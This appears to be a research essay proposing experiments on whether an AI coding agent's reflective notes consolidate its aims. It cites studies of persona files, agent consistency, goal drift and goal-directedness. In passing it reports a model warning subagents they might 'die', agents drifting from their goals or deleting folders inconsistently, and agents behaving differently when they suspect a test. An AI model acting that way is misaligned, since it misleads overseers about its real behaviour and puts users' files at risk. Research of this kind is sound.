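The personas in Lopez's survey sometimes had a form of persistent memory. On 10 April 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT remember past chats, and users said this helped their personas develop. The surge had begun before then, so the update probably did not start it. Users and personas also wrote "spores", files that define a persona so that it can reappear in a new chat, and shared guides to making them.

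A spore is much like the coding agent's "How I work" file, but it is meant to preserve a character. Lopez reports that most large models will sustain these personas, and that users often carried them from one company's model to another, sometimes at the persona's own suggestion. Because different models have different trained habits, a persona that survives the move must get its aims mainly from the text and from whatever the models have in common, not from reconciling one model's particular conflicts.

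Stored character does not always control behaviour either. In *ChatGPT Sentience, Identity, Emergence*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user describes a persona that at first forgot its identity in each new chat and later kept it. The user had trained it in self-reflection from the beginning, so the persona most likely came from the user's suggestions. When the user gave it a lot of tedious research, it sometimes slipped back into ordinary ChatGPT, and afterwards called that state "not her". This is one person's impression. In this account, a change of task brought back the trained assistant although the memory of the persona remained, which is consistent with the shallow-reflection view of how notes and habits interact.

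Reports from people who use agents for work are less dramatic and perhaps more relevant to the coding agent. Testers told Anthropic that earlier Claude models would acknowledge a faulty pattern in their work and then immediately repeat it. Testers with long experience of those models said Mythos Preview was the first they had seen follow through, because it worked out which assumption was wrong and what to change. Mythos Preview had also warned several subagents, copies that each do part of a job, that they might "die". When a user prompted it to review these messages, it said their emotional tone was off and attributed this to a prompt about speed. Anthropic presents these reports as impressions, without counts, and the corrections concerned how to do a job. The reports suggest that newer models act on their own criticism more reliably within a task, and the improvement came with new weights,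 not from months of accumulated notes.

Products that condense an agent's memory on a schedule, such as Anthropic's dreaming process, make reflection a routine part of its work. They improve the memory store, but the agent may still be inconsistent, for example by deleting a folder one day that it would have asked about a few days earlier.

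## Observations that would tell the two views apart

The two views predict different results for an experiment on the coding agent that could supply the before-and-after record missing from reports of deployed agents. Researchers would put the agent through many situations where caution and speed conflict, and record what it does. They would then let it work and review its logs for several weeks before testing it in the same kinds of situation again.

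| Observation | Consolidation claim | Shallow-reflection view |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among reflections | Notes from different weeks come to give the same aim and the same reasons for exceptions | Each note fits the week under review, and notes from different weeks conflict |
| Behaviour in situations the agent never reflected on | The agent does what its stated aim requires | The agent follows whichever habit the situation triggers |
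| Effect of more reflection | Notes and choices move towards one aim and then change little | Notes keep changing with the logs, and choices show no steady trend |
| Agents with different histories | Each settles on an aim shaped by its own history and keeps it when the work changes | Notes follow recent work, so they become alike once the agents do the same work |
| Unprompted costly action for the stated aim | The agent gives up time or task success for the aim when nobody has mentioned it | The agent names the aim when asked, but will pay no more for it than before |

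Agreement among notes is the easiest of these to observe but weak evidence on its own, because training alone can give a model a consistent vocabulary for describing itself. Behaviour in situations the agent never reflected on is much better evidence. A result could also fall between the two columns. If the notes settle on one aim but the agent's choices don't change, the consolidation claim fails, because it requires the aim to govern behaviour. If the choices change in a new direction after every review, the notes influence the agent without uniting its habits, which the shallow-reflection view allows.

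### Variance within and between situations

A simple measure shows whether an agent's choices have become more uniform. Let $p_s$ be the chance that the agent chooses caution over speed in situation $s$, and $\bar p$ the average of these chances over $n$ situations. If a cautious choice counts as 1 and a quick one as 0, the variance of the agent's choices splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\bar p(1-\bar p)}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac1n\sum_s p_s(1-p_s)}_{\text{within situations}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac1n\sum_s (p_s-\bar p)^2}_{\text{between situations}}$$

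The variance within situations is high when the agent acts unpredictably each time it meets the same case, so it measures a lack of coherence across runs. The variance between situations is high when the agent's tendency depends on the case. Suppose the agent is cautious 90% of the time in five situations and 10% of the time in five others. The average is 0.5, so the total variance is 0.25. The variance within each situation is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Each situation's rate is 0.4 from the average, so the variance between situations is 0.4² = 0.16.

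| Chance of caution in the ten situations | Total | Within situations | Between situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five at 0.9, five at 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| All at 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| All at 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Five at 1, five at 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

If reflection brings all ten situations to 0.9, the variance between them falls to 0 and the agent has become cautious in every situation. If reflection changes only the notes, the numbers stay as they are in the top row. If all ten situations drift to 0.5, the variance between them also falls to 0, but the variance within them rises to 0.25. That agent is effectively choosing at random each time and has not formed an aim.

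Researchers have to estimate each $p_s$ from repeated runs, and chance makes situations look more different than they are. An agent whose true $p_s$ is 0.5 in every situation, tested ten times in each, would show a variance between situations of about 0.02. With thirty runs, the minimum that Hägele and colleagues used, the variance would be below 0.01. Unlike their error-incoherence, which requires a correct answer for every task, this measure requires only a way to sort choices into cautious and quick ones.

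The sorting has to look at the agent's actions in some detail. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave 19 tasks to agents built on six models, for a total of 1,140 runs. The agents scored 0.87 on average for using the same tools in the same order each time, but only 0.69 for giving those tools the same arguments. The coding agent might likewise use the same delete command in every run but on a different folder. Consistency also seems to depend partly on the model. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), four models ranked in the same order for consistency on a question-answering test and on software repairs. A fair test would therefore compare an agent with its earlier self on the same model.

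The variance measure is still not enough, because a single aim can require different acts in different situations. An agent that wants nobody to lose work should ask before deleting the only copy of a file but go ahead and delete files that a command can regenerate. If the ten situations are split evenly between these two kinds, a perfectly consolidated agent belongs in the table's bottom row. Its variance between situations has risen from 0.16 to 0.25, even though it now serves a single aim.

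### One rule, tested on new situations

A better test is whether a single trade-off accounts for all the agent's choices, including those it has not reflected on. Researchers would fit a rule to the agent's behaviour in some situations and use it to predict behaviour in others. They would do this before and after the weeks of reflection.

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested four families of models, each with and without extended reasoning. They made 500 problems, each a choice between two options that rated low, medium or high on four attributes. Neither option was ever better on every attribute. One drug might be more effective but less safe, for example. For each model, they fitted a weight for each attribute to its choices on 400 problems, then used the weights to predict its choices on the other 100. The predictions were right 80.4% of the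 time. A rule that gave all attributes equal weight was 11% less accurate, and one that picked whichever option won on more attributes was 17% less accurate.

None of these models had kept notes, so an 80% success rate after reflection would mean little unless the rate had been lower at the start.

For the coding agent, the rule might look like this:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} \;=\; \beta_0 + \beta_L L - \beta_T T - \beta_N N$$

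Here $p$ is the chance that the agent asks before deleting. $L$ is 1 if the user could not get the files back and 0 otherwise, $T$ is the number of minutes that asking would take, and $N$ is 1 if the folder has a name like "old" and 0 otherwise. Suppose that after a month of reflection the fitted weights are $\beta_0=-2$, $\beta_L=4$, $\beta_T=0.1$ and $\beta_N=0$. The agent then asks about irreplaceable files in 88% of cases when asking takes no time and in 50% when it takes twenty minutes. It asks about replaceable files in 12% of cases when asking takes no time, and the folder's name makes no difference. Before reflection, the same agent might have given a large weight to the name and none to whether the files were replaceable.

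Freedman and Toni included a similar check for irrelevant features. In two versions of the drug problems, they replaced one attribute with the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border. The irrelevant attribute was the models' stated main reason in at most 0.3% of cases and the main influence in the fitted rule in at most 1.6%.

The held-out situations should involve different kinds of work, because rewording a question is too easy a test. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make more than 1.2 million choices between pairs of options while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no stated task. The setting changed the models' choices far more than paraphrasing or changing the temperature did. The rate at which a model traded one outcome for another shifted by a median factor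 of 2.47. In the coding agent's rule, 40 extra minutes cancel out the effect of the files being irreplaceable, since $4/0.1=40$. A shift of that size would turn 40 minutes into about 99, or about 16. More capable models were not more consistent. When the models ranked countries, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its choices significantly in 33 of 60 comparisons between settings, and the small Llama 8B model did so in 15.

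Researchers might fit the rule to test repairs and folder clean-ups, then use it to predict what the agent does when it moves a database or overwrites a configuration file. They could also give each kind of work its own weights and see how much the predictions improve. A large improvement would mean that the agent's values depend on context, as DragonGod expects. If reflection consolidates those values into a single set, the improvement should shrink as the agent reflects.

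An agent that asks about everything would pass too easily, because predicting "it will ask" would always be right. Researchers therefore need to compare the rule with simply guessing the agent's most common choice, and to include situations where the stated aim requires quick action. They also need to avoid averaging out the differences they are looking for. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two wrongs was worse, using twelve sets of cases for each model. The majority of a model's choices fitted some ranking of moral values in 36 of the 60 sets, but decisively in only 8. In 26 of 30 comparisons, presenting the same pairs in the opposite order changed the ranking or the way the choices failed to form one.

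When the researchers averaged each model's choices over all twelve sets, four of the five models had a neat ranking that put physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least serious. For three of them, the averaged ranking matched none of the sets that went into it. Averaging the coding agent's behaviour over a month could similarly suggest an aim that it did not follow in any single week. The models in this study answered without reasoning first, so the result may overstate how unstable a reasoning agent would be.

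Freedman and Toni's method can also check whether an agent acts on its stated aim. The attribute that models said mattered most to them matched the fitted rule's answer in only 61.0% of cases. Some mismatches were near ties, but mismatches also occurred when one attribute clearly dominated. In 314 cases where the stated and fitted attributes differed, the researchers hid one or the other and asked again. Hiding the fitted attribute changed the choice 59.2% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the stated one. If the coding agent's note gives "nobody loses work" as its aim, researchers could remove all information about backups from a task and see whether its choice changes. However, Freedman and Toni used artificial problems with two options, and a coding agent has many more ways to act.

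It would be wise to test the method first on agents whose aims are already known. Lucassen and colleagues similarly checked each part of their procedure against artificial examples with known answers before using it on real transcripts. Here, one agent's standing instructions could give it a single aim, while another's could give it a list of unrelated habits. If the held-out test cannot tell these two agents apart, it cannot detect consolidation.

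### Control conditions

A clear improvement on held-out situations could have causes other than reflection. To isolate the effect of reflection, researchers would run copies of the agent on the same model and the same work, varying only what the copies write and read. Each condition needs many copies, because an accident in an early session can shape what an agent does later.

One group of copies would keep logs but never reflect on them. If their choices become as uniform as those of the reflecting agents, keeping logs or doing the work caused the change.

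Another group of copies would write reflections that the software never retrieves. With fixed weights, these notes cannot influence later sessions, so this group should behave like the copies that never reflect. If it doesn't, something else must have carried over, perhaps a settings file that the agent edited while writing. This condition also separates the effect of writing a note from that of reading it. GPT-4o's opinions of Putin moved towards an essay it had written that was still in its context window, and such a change might not last beyond the session.

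A third group would read reflections of the same length and style that a different agent wrote about its own work. If these help as much as an agent's own reflections, the agent is responding to advice in general, or merely to the presence of such text, and gains nothing from reviewing its own past. This is plausible given the results in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested four memory systems with thirteen models in nine environments. In one system, which keeps only condensed lessons, removing the lessons lowered success on web tasks. Replacing them with corrupted lessons, irrelevant ones or meaningless symbols made little difference, and sometimes the agents did slightly better.

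Content matters more in some other settings. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) describes agents trained to use memory files. When the software first cleared an agent's context, the researchers split the run into copies that were identical except for the saved files. Blank files lowered success by 14.1 points on average, and files from another task lowered it by 11.5. The agent's own files helped it continue a task it had already begun, which may explain the contrast with Zhao's general lessons. An agent can also follow another agent's history too readily. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent models kept to their goal in a simulated trading job even under pressure to abandon it. But when they continued from the record of a weaker agent that had drifted, they often drifted as well.

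The researchers would then delete the note from some reflecting agents but keep the raw logs of their episodes. If the agents continue to act on the same aim, they are probably copying their own recorded behaviour and no longer need the note. Zhao and colleagues found that removing raw records of earlier work substantially reduced agents' performance on most tasks, while altering the condensed lessons beside them often had little effect. This difference persisted in larger models. If the coding agent instead returns to its old habits without the note, the note was governing its behaviour.

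Finally, researchers could give a fresh copy of the model only the notes. If it makes the same choices as the original in held-out situations, the notes contain the aim, and the logs and other stored state are unnecessary. If it makes different choices, the original's behaviour depended on something the notes left out. This test cannot show that the original reconciled its conflicting habits, because a user could have written the same notes. To check that, researchers would have to read the notes in order and look for a later note that resolves an earlier conflict and gives a reason.

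The consolidation claim would have strong support if the agents' own notes improved the held-out predictions, the first three conditions did not, deleting the notes removed the improvement, and the fresh copy showed the same improvement.

### Agents with opposite histories

Researchers could also have half the copies of one model work for a month with users who complain about lost files, and the other half with users who complain about needless questions. Both groups would then reflect on their work and move to the same mix of jobs.

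If both groups arrive at the same aim, that aim most likely comes from the character that training gave the model. Researchers can check this by asking a fresh copy, with no logs or notes, what it is trying to do. They should also expect agents to agree closely without any reflection. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), ten models from different developers, with no shared notes or history, faced 3,000 everyday dilemmas, and the values behind their choices correlated at 0.99 to 1.00 for every pair. The same study found that understanding a value did not reliably lead a model to act on it, so two agents might state the same aim and still treat an unfamiliar folder differently.

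If the two groups' notes differ after the first month but become alike during the mixed work, the notes are following the logs, which would support the shallow-reflection view. If the groups instead keep different aims through the mixed work, and those aims predict held-out choices, that would favour consolidation. Even then, an agent might keep its aim only because it copies the previous note at each review. Researchers could test this by hiding the earlier notes during one review. If the agent's behaviour had come to serve the aim, the agent should be able to work out the aim again from its recent logs.

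### Obstacles, later sessions and costs

An agent could pass all these tests by following one fixed rule well, so goal-directedness needs tests of its own.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's available resources and abilities to achieve a given goal. They compare what an agent achieves with what it could achieve if it fully used its abilities:

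$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{result of random choices}}{\text{result with full use of abilities} - \text{result of random choices}}$$

In one task, models had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, which they could measure as often as they liked with an inaccurate tool. The researchers tested each model's measuring skill separately to estimate how tall a tower it could build. Suppose random choices give a tower of 15 cm, a model's measuring skill would allow 19 cm, and the model builds 18 cm. Its goal-directedness score is 0.75, because it gained 3 of the 4 cm available above random choice. Models measured each block fewer times when this was part of a larger job than when it was the only job, and most fell short of full goal-directedness.

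The same researchers had models build a tower that fell over at a set height, to see whether they would start again. In another task, each action had a one-in-five chance of going wrong, and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted the work. The models ranked in roughly the same order on most of the tests, which suggests that goal-directedness is partly a stable trait. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat. The models date from early 2025 or earlier. The tests covered only goals stated in the prompt, while the coding agent's aim would come from its own notes.

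To adapt the method, researchers would first check that the coding agent can make a safe copy of a folder when asked, because a failure to protect files might otherwise only reflect a lack of skill. They would then give it a clean-up job while the user is away and see whether it makes a copy unprompted. To make the test harder, they could fill the disk so that the agent has to find somewhere else to put the copy.

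The opposite test is to remove the reason for a habit and see whether the habit continues. Psychologists distinguish habitual from goal-directed behaviour partly in this way, by changing the value of the outcome, since a habit tends to continue anyway. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available OpenAI model, which had to cross a grid to reach a goal. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and opened it in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. The equivalent test for the coding agent is to have the user explain that a complete backup exists and that questions are holding up the work. An agent that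 cares about lost work can now delete the folder, while one that has only learned to ask will probably ask again.

Tests of a beyond-episode goal have to run across sessions. In *Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift in a simulated stock market, every agent drifted to some degree, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to its goal for up to 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Agents were more likely to drift by doing nothing, such as failing to sell shares that no longer fitted their goal, than by making bad trades. Tests of the coding agent should therefore count omissions as well as deletions. For example, if Monday's session starts a backup that will finish after the session ends, researchers could see whether Wednesday's session checks that the backup worked, even though its task doesn't mention it.

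The strongest sign of an aim would be a sacrifice that the agent makes without prompting. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) shows how to measure such a preference. The researchers had models choose among options that differed in price, view and floor, and calculated from the choices how many Hong Kong dollars each feature was worth to a model. For the coding agent, the ratio $\beta_L/\beta_T$ measures the preference in minutes. The minutes have to come out of a budget that the agent needs for its task, because the agent gives up nothing in a hypothetical sacrifice. Suppose the agent would spend 5 minutes protecting irreplaceable files before reflection and 40 minutes afterwards, in tasks that never mention the files. That would be hard to explain as a change of wording, although this test needs the control conditions too.

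### Herd's experiments, leading questions and test awareness

*LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* proposes experiments to test whether reasoning can change a model's goals at all. Herd would get models to reason about their goals, then measure changes in what they say they believe and what they do. He would vary the model, conversation length, temperature, type of task and scripted prompts. Early experiments might look for any conditions under which a model reports that its goals have changed.

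Current models may not reason deeply enough to reach such a point alone, so Herd suggests having a second model insert leading questions, ethical paradoxes or hostile arguments into the agent's context. These would stand in for the more varied reasoning of future systems. He offers these ideas as a starting point and describes himself as a theoretician, not an experimenter.

This design can show that a change of goals is possible, but it is a poor test of consolidation because a leading question can prompt the answer. An agent asked whether its habits serve one deeper purpose is quite likely to say that they do. Researchers could reduce the problem by comparing three scripts of equal length. One would suggest that the agent's habits share a purpose, another that they do not, and the third would cover an unrelated subject. If the agent's stated aim matches whichever script it was given, the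 script produced it. The ordinary reflection prompt needs the same check, since asking an agent to describe "your values" implies that it has some. A neutral prompt might ask only what happened this week and what to do differently.

Test awareness is harder to remove. An agent that recognises a test may act as its notes describe because it expects someone to compare its behaviour with them, and this would look just like consolidation. Repeated exposure makes this worse, because the agent reviews its own logs and could notice that it has met thirty unfamiliar folders in a week. Herd distrusts studies that claim to have fooled leading models into believing an invented scenario, so he set his session with Opus 4.1 in an openly hypothetical future. That avoids the question of whether the model was fooled, but it cannot show what the model would do if it thought the files were real.

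Arghal and colleagues add that a scheming system could also pass a behavioural test. They therefore examined the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, and recovered a rough map of the grid and some of the model's planned moves. This method would be much harder to apply to the coding agent, because an aim like "nobody loses work" has no known layout to compare with what is found inside the model.

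The best available check is to test the agent during real work without its knowledge. With the users' consent, and with backups the agent cannot see, researchers could record every deletion it makes in ordinary sessions and fit the same rule to those deletions. If the agent asks about irreplaceable files in 90% of test sessions and 40% of ordinary ones, the rule fitted to the test sessions describes how it behaves when it suspects a test, and the rule fitted to the ordinary sessions is the better guide to its aims.
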